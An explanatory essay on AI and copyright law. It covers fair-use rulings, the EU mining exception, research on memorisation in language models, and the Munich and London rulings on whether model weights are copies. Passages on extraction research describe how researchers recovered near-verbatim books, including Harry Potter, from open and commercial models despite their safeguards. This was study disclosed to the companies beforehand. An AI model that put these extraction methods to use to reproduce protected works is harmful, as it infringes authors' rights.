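A *reductio ad absurdum* refutes a claim by showing that it leads to an absurd conclusion. Smit finds an unusual version in Alsup's ruling and calls it a "reverse reductio". The judge first describes the model as if it were a person, saying that it learns, and then describes people as if they were models. On this argument, if companies had to pay for training, children would have to pay for learning to write. That would be outrageous, so companies shouldn't have to pay either.

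Smit expects arguments like this to recur in AI disputes because people already use the brain metaphor in both directions. President Trump came close to making one in a July 2025 speech that Smit quotes. Trump said that AI developers can't be expected to pay for every article, then went straight to what happens when "you read an article and learn from it".

The comparison between a child reading and a company training a model works only if the two don't differ in any relevant way. A legislature could easily require payment for copying millions of books into a commercial product without making children pay to read. US law already makes such distinctions. The fair use statute lists teaching, including multiple copies for classroom use, among its examples of purposes that can be fair, and requires judges to consider whether a use is commercial.

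Alsup can be read more charitably. Lawyers often treat two different things alike because the reason for a rule applies to both, without believing that the things are the same. Smit concedes in a footnote that Alsup may have meant something like this, but complains that the judge should then have explained why training and reading are similar enough. We can try to supply that explanation by asking why the law leaves human readers alone.

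One reason for letting people learn freely from what they read is that reading makes no copy, which isn't true of training. Another is that charging people for what they remember would be unworkable and intrusive. A company, however, could pay once, before training. Meta discussed spending up to 100 million dollars on licences, but found that publishers generally didn't hold the necessary rights. A third reason is that readers become writers, which copyright law is meant to encourage. This partly applies to models, because people write with their help, though large numbers of cheap books might discourage other writers.

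The reason that carries over best from people to models is that copyright protects an author's expression but leaves ideas, methods and style free for everyone. A crime writer can't stop a student from picking up her way of building suspense. By the same reasoning, she can't object merely because a model's output has it too. Alsup and Chhabria agree on this point. As a legal analogy, then, the argument still limits what authors can claim in a model's output, but it doesn't entitle a company to copy their books in the first place. The company has to justify that copying under the rest of the fair use analysis.

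### Conditions for fair learning

Some researchers keep the word "learning" and try to say when learning is fair. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) observes that most work on copyright and language models compares outputs with training data, and proposes examining how the developer trained the model instead. Its test is whether any training decision substantially affected how much the model memorised. This resembles the product liability question of whether a design choice was a substantial factor in causing harm.

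Wei and colleagues try the method on Pythia, an open-source model. Its training data combined 22 datasets, and the people who assembled it repeated the ones they thought best, so the model saw Wikipedia, for example, up to three times. The developers chose at random which texts to train on and which to hold back for testing. This lets Wei and colleagues estimate how repetition affected memorisation, separately from other differences between texts. For one measure, they give the model 40 tokens of a text and check whether it continues with exactly the next 10. The effect of repetition matters in practice because the *New York Times* alleges that Microsoft gave the newspaper's articles extra weight in training.

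This is a better question for a court than whether a model resembles a pupil, because experiments can help answer it. A developer could also act on the answer, for example by repeating fewer texts. But a judge would still have to decide how much memorisation is "substantial". Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that the measures count a memorised fact the same way as a memorised line of poetry, though copyright protects only the poetry.

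The larger difficulty is the ideal behind this approach, that a model should learn facts and ideas but none of the author's expression. Meta made a related argument in *Kadrey*, and Chhabria rejected it. Models learn from word choice, word order and syntax, which are how authors express themselves. Chhabria contrasted this with Google's searchable database of books, which would work just as well if the books were gibberish. A language model needs well-written text, and according to Alsup's order, Anthropic valued books like the authors' for their good writing. A developer that trains a model on novels for their prose may be able to keep it from reciting them, but can hardly claim that it learns nothing from how they are written.

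### Mining instead of reading

EU law has a list of specific copyright exceptions rather than a general fair use defence. According to Smit, the only one that realistically fits the training of a commercial model is the exception for text and data mining in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in large collections, as when researchers scan thousands of medical papers for mentions of a side effect. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose, unless the rights holder has opted out.

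European lawyers therefore argue about whether training is mining. Mining is another metaphor, as Smit points out, and it leads people to different inferences. A miner digs out what is valuable and leaves the rest, so the word suggests a developer who wants the facts in a text and doesn't care about the wording. That fits the search for side effects better than it fits a model learning to write. Critics such as the scholars Dornis and Stober make much the same objection, saying that generative models learn from the expression itself and that the result competes with the authors.

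So far the critics are losing. The EU's AI Act refers to the mining exception in its rules for model developers, and courts in Hamburg (2024) and Munich (2025) have said that the exception can cover training if the developer meets the conditions. (The Hamburg case concerned a related exception for scientific research, and copies that remain in the weights raise a separate question.) But the European position is quite different from Alsup's, because the opt-out in Article 4 lets a publisher forbid a company to train on a book, even though the publisher can't forbid people who have bought the book to learn from it.

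The argument about competition may also arise in Europe, because the Berne Convention, an international copyright treaty, requires that an exception not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work. Smit doubts that a single author could easily prove such a conflict. A novelist would have to show that training on her novel in particular had hurt her sales, when the developer had also used millions of other works.

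### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided the first US appeal on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions in plain language. To train it, Ross's contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and four to six passages from judicial opinions that were graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor used Westlaw's headnotes to frame the questions.

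Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the court, describes Ross's program as learning what makes a passage responsive to a question. The court still held that copyright protects the headnotes and that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. A law student may study headnotes for years and then open a rival research service. If the law gave training the same freedom, however much copying it took, Ross should have won.

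The court limited its decision. Montgomery-Reeves calls it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and notes that Ross's program was not generative. The program wrote nothing new and only returned passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns. Alsup had already relied on that difference in 2025 when he declined to follow the trial court's ruling against Ross. Third Circuit decisions also don't bind the California courts that heard the Anthropic and Meta cases.

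Both sides expect the ruling to matter anyway. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) writes for the Copyright Alliance that the reasoning threatens generative AI companies too. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Copyright lawyers expect its reach to be tested almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

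Before the ruling, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) listed two other differences between Ross's case and those against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: headnotes are not very creative, and Ross competed more directly with the owner of the works it used. The first difference gives novelists a stronger claim than Thomson Reuters, since the law protects fiction more than factual writing. The second makes their claim weaker, because some law firms switched from Westlaw to Ross, whereas the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* offered no evidence that they had lost any readers because of Llama.

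## Memorising: what the weights hold

The authors who sued Anthropic and Meta did not show that the models gave users substantial copies of their books. But a model's weights could hold a book that no user has ever received, and "memorise" is the usual word for this. To most people it suggests a student learning lines for an exam. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, think the term unfortunate for that reason. They insist that it isn't a metaphor, though, because machine learning researchers use it for a property of models that they can define and measure. (Lemley, a law professor, has represented defendants in AI copyright disputes, including both of these cases.)

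### A definition in four parts

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, define memorisation for lawyers. A model has memorised a text if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone could reconstruct the text from the model. Any method counts, even one that nobody has discovered yet. The papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in AD 79 held their text all along, though scholars have only recently managed to read some of it, with scans and machine learning. So a failed attempt to recover a text doesn't prove that the text is absent.
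2. The result would be a near-exact copy. A changed comma makes no difference, but a summary or an imitation of the author's style doesn't qualify.
3. The copy would cover a substantial portion of the original. A stock phrase such as "once upon a time" isn't enough.
4. The original was in the training data. An image model that never saw Elsa from *Frozen* might still generate a character very like her, but it can't have memorised her.

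Suppose a chatbot's training data included a newspaper article. A student asks about the event it covers, and the chatbot outputs three paragraphs of the article word for word. Cooper and Grimmelmann call this regurgitation, whatever the user intended. If a lawyer enters the article's opening and the chatbot outputs the rest, the regurgitation is also extraction, because the lawyer was trying to get the text. Reconstruction covers any way of recovering the article, including methods that don't use a prompt. Memorisation is the property of the weights that makes all three possible, and training determines it before anyone enters a prompt.

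A text can therefore be in the weights without ever reaching a user. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this, loosely, with Google's database of scanned books. Google stores every page, but it always withholds one snippet on each page and one whole page in every ten from searchers. A filter on a chatbot can likewise block a memorised article without changing the weights.

The economist Tyler Cowen has mocked the idea that a model contains whatever people can get out of it. He wrote that with a precise enough way of measuring and translating, anyone could find the day's *New York Times* on a toothpick. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that people could get any text from a toothpick this way, so the text must come from the measuring instructions. Similarly, a chatbot that repeats a sentence on request doesn't show that the model contains it, since the user supplied the sentence. By contrast, in the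 examples that the *New York Times* filed against OpenAI, the prompt contained the start of an article, and ChatGPT continued with hundreds of words that were not in the prompt.

### Multiplying the probabilities

The standard test uses a 100-token passage from the training data. A researcher prompts the model with the first 50 tokens and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50 (about 37 words). In the simplest version, the software always picks the most probable token, so each passage gives a single yes-or-no result.

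Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, following the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different text. It is more informative to ask how likely the exact passage is. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculate this by multiplying the probabilities of the true tokens:

P(passage) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

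Here *p*₁ is the probability of the true first token given the prompt, *p*₂ that of the true second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on. A single run of the passage through the model gives all 50 probabilities, so researchers don't have to generate the text thousands of times. They do need access to the probabilities, so much of this work uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

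| Probability of each true token | Probability of all 50 | How often the passage appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60% | Three tries in five |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | About one try in 200 |
| 0.3 | 7 × 10⁻²⁷ | Practically never |

With a probability of 0.3 per token, a computer that made a billion tries every second since the Big Bang would have produced the passage about three times.

A good language model can predict many of the words in a passage it has never seen, but not all of them. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, give the example of a training text that contains a woman's phone number. Any good model will predict "is" after "phone number", but only a model trained on this text will predict the right digits. They compared models with reference models that had been trained less on the same texts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, a tenth of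 the token positions accounted for between 30 and 89 percent of the gains in log-probability. To give a 50-token passage a 60 percent probability, a model has to be nearly certain of each token, even where the writer could have chosen many others.

*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) illustrates memorisation with the linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. After "Colorless", Meta's Llama 3 70B gave "green" a probability of 0.2, compared with 0.003 for "red" or "blue". It then gave every later word a probability above 0.9. The meaning of the words can't explain such high probabilities, so the sentence must have been in the model's training data.

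Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the model's probability of producing it is at least 0.1 percent, or about 0.87 per token. To test whether passages could reach that threshold by chance, they tested Llama models on books published after training had ended. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, excluding the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the highest probability among about 62,000 passages was roughly one in ten quadrillion. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books. From one such book, they extracted only famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4's training data very probably included these quotations from other sources.

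Some researchers still doubt that output can prove memorisation, since models sometimes reproduce text that was not in their training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes this doubt to *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), among others, and responds by running the same test on similar text that the model can't have seen. For short passages, the doubt is justified. The model OLMo 2 32B completed 7.5 percent of 10-token passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data, but also 1.8 percent of those from matched articles outside it, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictable text. Another published test counts a quotation as memorised if a researcher can find a shorter prompt that makes the model output it. By that test, Llama 2 13B had memorised a well-known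 line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model's release.

For 50-token passages from books, the matched comparison supports the opposite conclusion. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probability threshold that separates memorised from merely predictable text lies between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book, which is an average of only 0.29 to 0.38 per token. So for some books, a passage averaging 0.3 per token can be evidence of memorisation, even though nobody would ever see the model produce it.

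This is hard to fit into the four-part definition. Someone who already has the book can show that training left a trace of the passage in the weights, but someone without it couldn't get the passage out by trying prompts, so it's doubtful that anyone could "reconstruct" a copy. Cooper and colleagues therefore call text "extractable" only if it passes the matched comparison and is also almost certain to appear within a realistic number of tries. What counts as extractable may change as search methods improve. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a follow-up, looks for slightly altered copies as well as exact ones. With such methods, a passage that would take a thousand random tries can often be recovered almost word for word in one.

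### Which books come out

The 2025 book study tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used in training Llama. Cooper and colleagues picked half the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including famous titles and books by authors who were suing Meta, so the sample isn't representative. They tested a passage starting every ten characters in each book, which made about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's coverage is the share of its text that falls inside at least one passage above a chosen probability.

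The models in this table all trained on Books3:

| Model | *Harry Potter*, passages at 1% or more | *Harry Potter*, at 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, at 1% or more | *Sandman Slim*, at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At the study's usual threshold of 0.1 percent, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 96.3 percent. The model had also memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. But no model in the study had memorised more than a small fraction of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, whose name is on the case against Meta. Models of similar size can also differ widely on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1 percent in Llama 3.1 70B, but 3.9 percent in DeepSeek's 67-billion-weight model and 5.8 percent in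 Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 percent of the passages that the researchers drew at random from the whole of Books3. That average is accurate, but an author can learn almost nothing from it about a single book.

High coverage doesn't mean a user can print out the book. The test supplies 50 tokens of the real text for every 50 it tries to recover, so anyone who used it to copy a novel would need half the novel to begin with. The study also doesn't contradict the experts in *Kadrey*, who couldn't get more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of Llama, because Cooper and colleagues measured memorisation in pieces of about 37 words. By that measure, they found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another of the plaintiffs.

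*Harry Potter* is the exception. Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages when given only "Mr. and Mrs. D". The copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting or in British versus American spelling.

Popularity probably explains part of the spread, because the internet has many copies and quotations of famous books. Models from Meta, Alibaba and Google all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which many websites quote. But popularity can't explain why Llama 1 and Llama 3.1 differ so much on *Harry Potter*. Larger models tend to memorise more, and within each size class the newer Llama models usually memorised more than the older ones, so Meta's training choices must matter too.

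Cooper co-wrote most of the work described so far, so much of the evidence comes from one overlapping group of researchers. This is less worrying because others can repeat the work. The Llama weights and the code for the book study are public.

### Commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep the weights private and add safeguards against copying. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. Counting only long stretches of near-verbatim text, they recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They told the companies and waited 90 days before publishing.

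These figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorised, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 also refused to continue after the first chapter, so how much more it could have reproduced is unknown. *Harry Potter* isn't typical either. The team tried eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that Llama was known to have memorised, and most attempts recovered 10 percent or less.

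*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and others, reports that the output of fine-tuned commercial models matched 85 to 90 percent of the text of some books. Authors Alliance quotes the findings in its post *On Memorization*, while warning against overstating the threat. Cooper argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that the headline figures are invalid, and has a strong case. The study counts any match of five words, such as "two cups on the table", and pools the matches from a hundred attempts at each excerpt. Its prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a model could arrive at some of the author's phrases just by expanding the summary.

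The study did not test books published after training, which would have shown how many of the matches are accidental. The researchers did fine-tune a version of GPT-4o on synthetic stories, and they describe its extraction as near zero. By the same five-word measure, that version still covered 19.4 percent of *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper accepts the study's long verbatim stretches, one of about 460 words, as genuine extraction. They are good evidence that the models had memorised parts of these books, though not most of them.

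### How much the weights could hold

Morris and colleagues estimated the most a model can memorise. They trained hundreds of models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so anything a model could predict about it must have been memorised. The amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Models trained on ordinary text memorised until they reached capacity, then their memorisation of particular items fell as they began to generalise.

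The figure varies with the method, and there is evidently no single constant that holds for all models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares 3.6 bits with an earlier estimate of 2 bits by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who taught models made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the random-data method with a different kind of model and finds about 0.8.

Even the highest estimate, 3.6 bits per weight, is far too low for a model to store all its training data. Llama 3 70B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 17 bits each, enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 128,000, they take up about 32 terabytes. The model's 70 billion weights could hold about 32 gigabytes, a thousandth as much. But a 100,000-token novel takes up only about 1.7 million bits, so the weights could hold nearly 150,000 such novels if they held nothing else. At 0.8 bits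 per weight, they could hold about 33,000.

This calculation is rough, because Morris and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion weights and real prose, which is partly predictable, needs fewer bits than random data. Still, it is enough to refute two common arguments. A model can't contain all its training data, as some critics imply it does, and its small size compared with the data doesn't rule out its containing a particular book.

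### A filing cabinet

The Wolters Kluwer blog post *The city in panic over its chatty machines* criticises the picture of a model as a filing cabinet full of copyrighted works, correctly objecting that models are not databases. Each document in a cabinet has its own place and label, whereas a single weight can contribute to many different texts. Cooper and Grimmelmann add that training builds no index, so nobody can look up where a text is or get a list of what the model has memorised. Models also don't retain everything they were trained on, as *Sandman Slim* shows, though the filing cabinet picture suggests they do.

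The post also argues that verbatim output is rare, comes from adversarial prompting and doesn't imply a stored copy. It compares the model to a wine connoisseur, who can identify a vintage without having its chemical formula in the brain. Verbatim output is rare for most books, but Llama 3.1 70B produced the whole *Harry Potter* book from a few opening letters, with no safeguards to get around. That goes far beyond recognition, which is all that identifying a wine takes.

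In a 2025 essay that Cooper and colleagues quote, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini argues that when someone extracts a long and distinctive piece of training data from a model, "the only possible explanation" is that the model has stored it somewhere inside. This seems right. A finished model runs without its training data, so words that aren't in the prompt must come from the weights. The blog post denies that the weights hold a "bitwise copy" or any stable embodiment of a protected work, and says copying happens only at output. But an MP3 isn't a bitwise copy of a CD either, and Llama 3.1 70B's weights are stable enough to produce the same near-exact text of *Harry Potter* whenever someone repeats the procedure.

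The post's practical objection to the cabinet metaphor is that it may lead legislators to restrict training, and with it research that depends on text mining, when they could regulate outputs instead. Legislators could accept that argument and still agree with Carlini about what the weights hold.

### A compressed file

Franceschelli and colleagues describe training as compression. On their account, the weights are a compressed version of the training data, and the prompt is the key that unlocks a particular item. Emad Mostaque, then head of the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, said something similar in 2022, when he described 100 terabytes of images "squished" into a file of a few gigabytes. An expert for the authors who sued Anthropic compared training with making a ZIP file that loses some of the contents. (Real ZIP files lose nothing.)

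Sag, in *The Fallacy of Compression*, accepts that "compression" is an accurate description for computer scientists but thinks it thoroughly misleads everyone else. People know compression from MP3s and JPEGs, which treat every file by the same rules and give back something that looks or sounds like the original. A model's memorisation is uneven, and nobody can predict which works it will keep. Sag objects that the word "compression" lets people skip the hard question of how much of a given work the model has retained.

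The computer scientists' sense of the word follows from the probabilities. If two people have the same model, one can send the other the next token in −log₂(*p*) bits, where *p* is the token's probability. For the 50-token passage in the first table, the total is less than 1 bit if each token has a probability of 0.99, about 8 bits at 0.9 and about 87 at 0.3. Without the model, the passage takes 850 bits, at 17 bits per token.

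This supports Franceschelli and colleagues up to a point, because the information left out of the compressed text must come from the model's weights. But the same method also shortens a letter that someone wrote this morning, which wasn't in the training data, because the model can predict much of its English. Calling a model a compressor therefore doesn't establish that it contains any particular work.

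The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Franceschelli and colleagues acknowledge that training compresses some items almost perfectly and others with heavy losses, but they still conclude that the weights can count as a copy or an adaptation of any item in the training data, depending on how well training preserved it. Sag's demand that memorisation be measured work by work fits the book study better. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. Cooper and Grimmelmann's amended version is probably the best short description, because it adds that some parts of the picture are much less blurry than others and a few are perfectly sharp.

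### Statistical patterns

AI companies generally say that models learn patterns. Anthropic told a court that its model stores "statistical correlations" drawn from texts, not the texts themselves. This is a good description of what happens to most books. It predicts that a model will write fluent new prose and that an attempt to extract the novel *Sandman Slim* will fail.

A pattern can be arbitrarily specific. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that "regarded" follows "widely" in the first sentence of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*. A model that learns enough patterns like this has memorised the book. Llama 3.1 70B holds *Harry Potter* only as statistical relationships between tokens, but it can still reproduce the book. So even if the companies' statement is true of every weight in a model, it doesn't show that the model contains no copies. An internal Anthropic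 report said that models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT," according to a court filing that Authors Alliance quotes.

### Human memory

The comparison with human memory is more accurate than the cabinet or the ZIP file in several ways. Models, like people, memorise a text better when they see it repeatedly, and they recall more of it when given a longer cue. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* was about 12.5 percent with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. People, like models, also retain some texts and lose others, with no index of which ones they have kept.

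People who have read *Harry Potter* three times can retell the plot and perhaps quote a few lines, but hardly any could write out 300 pages with most of the commas right. Because human memory usually keeps the gist and drops the wording, people may assume that a model which has "learned from" a novel has done the same. Time alone doesn't alter a model's weights, though people may expect the text to fade from them like a poem learned at school.

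Another difference is that people generally know which poems they can recite, while a model has no list of the texts it has memorised. If a novelist asks a chatbot whether it has memorised her book, its answer is therefore poor evidence. She would need someone to test the model passage by passage against a copy of the book.

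## Copying: how courts decide whether a model contains the works

Copyright law gives authors control over reproduction, the making of copies, but not over memorising. A judge who accepts that a model has memorised a song must therefore still decide whether the model's weights are a copy of it. If they are, everyone who downloads the model also copies the song. Smit notes that people have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times.

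### What the companies told the Copyright Office

In 2023 the US Copyright Office invited comments on AI. Google said that a model consists of numerical weights and that "there is no copy of the training data" in it, in any format. OpenAI called its model a "large string of numbers" that reflects statistical relationships. It also said that, "like a person who has read a book and sets it down", a model has no access to its training information once it has learned from it.

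Smit quotes both submissions and finds two strategies in them. One is to "atomize" the model, breaking it into parts so small and abstract that none could be anyone's work. The other is to describe the model in human terms, as something that reads and remembers. The strategies support each other, since a lawyer who accepts both will picture a brain that has kept only patterns.

The atomizing argument starts from the true statement that no single number in a model copies a work, but the same reasoning would imply that a digital photograph copies nothing. A digital photograph is also a string of numbers, and it copies the picture if someone can recover the picture from all of them together.

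OpenAI's comparison with a reader is also partly right, because a finished model runs without its training data. But it leads people to infer that only the gist of a book remains, and Llama 3.1 70B retains more than the gist of *Harry Potter*. The inference can also fail for people, since an actor who has put down the script can still perform the play.

When a model reproduces a work, the companies treat it as an unintended glitch and call it memorisation rather than storage or copying. Smit believes this vocabulary has deterred lawyers from using mechanical words like "storage" and "copying". One example is the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz, who wrote of the image generator Midjourney that such models "know what a stormtrooper looks like" and can reproduce it, but that this isn't storage. Guadamuz uses the companies' kind of language here, but he may have reached his legal opinion on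 other grounds.

In its 2025 report on training, issued in a pre-publication version, the Copyright Office recognised that a model's weights can contain copies of works. Whether they contain a copy of a particular work depends, in the Office's view, on whether the model has retained a substantial amount of that work's protected expression. Under this test, a model is not necessarily a copy of everything in its training data. The report is advisory and does not bind US courts.

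### An older argument about piano rolls

The argument that a model can't contain a copy of a work because nobody can read the work in its numbers resembles one that courts heard about player piano rolls. A player piano plays a tune from the holes punched in a paper roll. In the early twentieth century, manufacturers in the United States and Germany sold these rolls without paying composers, and argued that a roll couldn't be a copy of the music because nobody could read the music from it. Smit recounts how they won. In *White-Smith v. Apollo* (1908), the US Supreme Court held that a copy of a composition had to be a written or printed record in intelligible notation. Composers could stop people from printing their sheet music but not from selling the rolls, which were more popular.

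Legislators then changed the law. A 1908 revision of the Berne Convention gave composers control over adapting their works to instruments that reproduce them mechanically. The US Copyright Act of 1976 covers works that people can perceive only with the aid of a machine. In the EU, a 2001 directive gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", which includes partial copies and copies that exist only briefly.

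Lawyers call this technological neutrality, and it defeats the argument that weights can't be a copy merely because they are numbers. A machine can produce a tune from a roll or lyrics from weights, even though a person can't do so by looking at them. Smit's modern example is OpenAI's Sora, which produced perfect images of the comic-book heroes Asterix and Obelix when prompted only with the name of their illustrator, "Uderzo". The user hadn't supplied the drawings, so unless the system fetched them from somewhere else, they came from the weights. Smit says the weights work like a master copy from which the system makes others.

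The comparison with piano rolls is imperfect because anyone with patience can work out which hole plays which note, whereas a model spreads what it has retained across many weights. Smit sees two ways for judges to respond. They can require a functional presence, meaning that the work appears in the output and the model is clearly the cause, or they can require the author to point to the work inside the model and explain how it is stored. Nobody can do that yet, so under the second test no model would legally contain a copy, and the law would in effect reward developers with immunity because their models are hard to understand.

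The functional approach also seems better because, once it is clear that a long text came from the weights, knowing which weights are responsible would add very little. Similarly, a compressed archive can contain a novel even though a person can't find chapter three by inspecting the bytes.

### Munich and London

In November 2025, a German and an English court ruled within a week of each other on whether a model was a copy, and reached opposite results. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, brought the German case. In the English case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion.

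| | *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Munich) | *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (London) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the court | Lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had output in response to simple prompts | No claim that the weights contained any particular photograph |
| Picture of the model | An object in which training has fixed the lyrics, though only as probabilities | The product of patterns learned in training, with no works stored in it |
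| Legal test | Whether the weights are a reproduction "by any means and in any form" | Whether the model is an "infringing copy" that Stability AI brought into the UK |
| Result | The models contained copies of the lyrics | The model was not an infringing copy |

OpenAI argued in Munich, much as it had in Washington, that its models reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole and do not store particular texts. The judges compared the original lyrics with ChatGPT's output and concluded that the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. They therefore found that the weights contained the lyrics in recoverable form. It did not matter that the lyrics were there only as probabilities, because EU law covers copies in any form.

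OpenAI also relied on the EU exception for text and data mining. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies a developer makes to train a model, but not copies that stay in the weights afterwards. Smit had argued the same in an earlier article, reasoning that the exception permits copying for analysis and that a song that remains in the finished model no longer serves that purpose.

The lyrics in ChatGPT's answers were separate infringements. OpenAI argued that its users were responsible for these because they had written the prompts, but the court held OpenAI responsible. The prompts were simple requests for the lyrics, while OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and was running them. Cooper and Grimmelmann's contrast between a model and a video recorder supports this result. A recorder copies any programme equally well and its user chooses which one, whereas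 training has already made a model much better at producing some texts than others before any user arrives.

The judgment came from a regional court and was open to appeal.

The London case raised a different question, although commentators often compare the two. Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion outside the UK, so Getty couldn't win under UK law by objecting to the training, and it dropped several of its claims. It was left arguing that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. Getty said it only had to show that making the weights in the UK would have infringed copyright. The judge, Joanna Smith, stressed that Getty did not claim that the weights included a reproduction of any of its works.

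Smith reasoned that something is a copy of a work only if it contains the work or once did, and nobody had tried to show that this model did. Similarly, if a baker photocopies a cookbook without permission and bakes a cake from it, the photocopy infringes, but that does not make the cake a copy of the cookbook. Smith later gave Getty permission to appeal on the point.

### How much of the disagreement is about metaphor

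Most of the difference between the two results can be explained without the two pictures of a model, as a storage medium in Munich and a learner of patterns in London. GEMA named nine songs and showed the model producing them, whereas Getty did not identify any photograph in the weights. Had Getty brought the same case in Munich, the judges there would have had no output to compare with an original. The statutes also differed, since the Munich court was asked whether somebody had reproduced a work and the London court whether an imported product was an infringing copy. So did the products, as GEMA's case concerned a text model and Getty's an image model. Both rulings are consistent with the view that a model contains copies of the works it has memorised and of no others.

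The metaphors do matter in one respect. Concluding that weights store no works because they are the product of learned patterns assumes that a pattern can't also be a copy. The Munich judges instead thought that a set of probabilities could be a copy if it was specific enough, which agrees better with the research on memorisation. In 2023, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini extracted near-copies of some training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion itself. If an English court hears a case with evidence like GEMA's, a judge who starts from the London court's description of weights could wrongly conclude that the model contains no copies.

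GEMA's second case was against Suno, a company whose model generates songs. In July 2026 the Munich court compared that model with JPEG and MP3 files, which are lossy, meaning they save space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice. The comparison is a good answer to a developer who says that a model's version of a song is inexact, because an MP3 is also inexact but is still a copy of the recording.

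Sag's objection to the word "compression" applies here, however, because a model retains works far less evenly than an MP3 program does. The MP3 comparison explains why a song that a model has retained counts as a copy, but it gives no reason to think that the model has retained any particular song. To show that it has, a songwriter needs evidence of the kind GEMA brought against OpenAI.

### Knowing a poem by heart

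Guadamuz prefers the London ruling and hopes that the Munich one will turn out to be an outlier. The argument that Smit picks out comes from a comment on the Getty case. Guadamuz wrote that the law gives authors control over reproduction but not over memorisation, "otherwise memorizing a poem could land you in court". Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A person who learns a poem by heart does not infringe copyright.
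2. A model that memorises a poem does the same thing as the person.
3. So a model that memorises a poem does not infringe copyright either.

Smit recognises this as another reverse reductio, like Judge Alsup's remark about schoolchildren in the Anthropic case, and objects to the second step. Human memory is fallible and may change with each recall, whereas a model's weights are fixed numbers that a company can sell around the world. Smit suggests that if people could take in books as models sometimes do, copyright would probably never have existed, or only in a very different form. Readers would go to a library once, scan all the books they might ever need, and never want a copy again.

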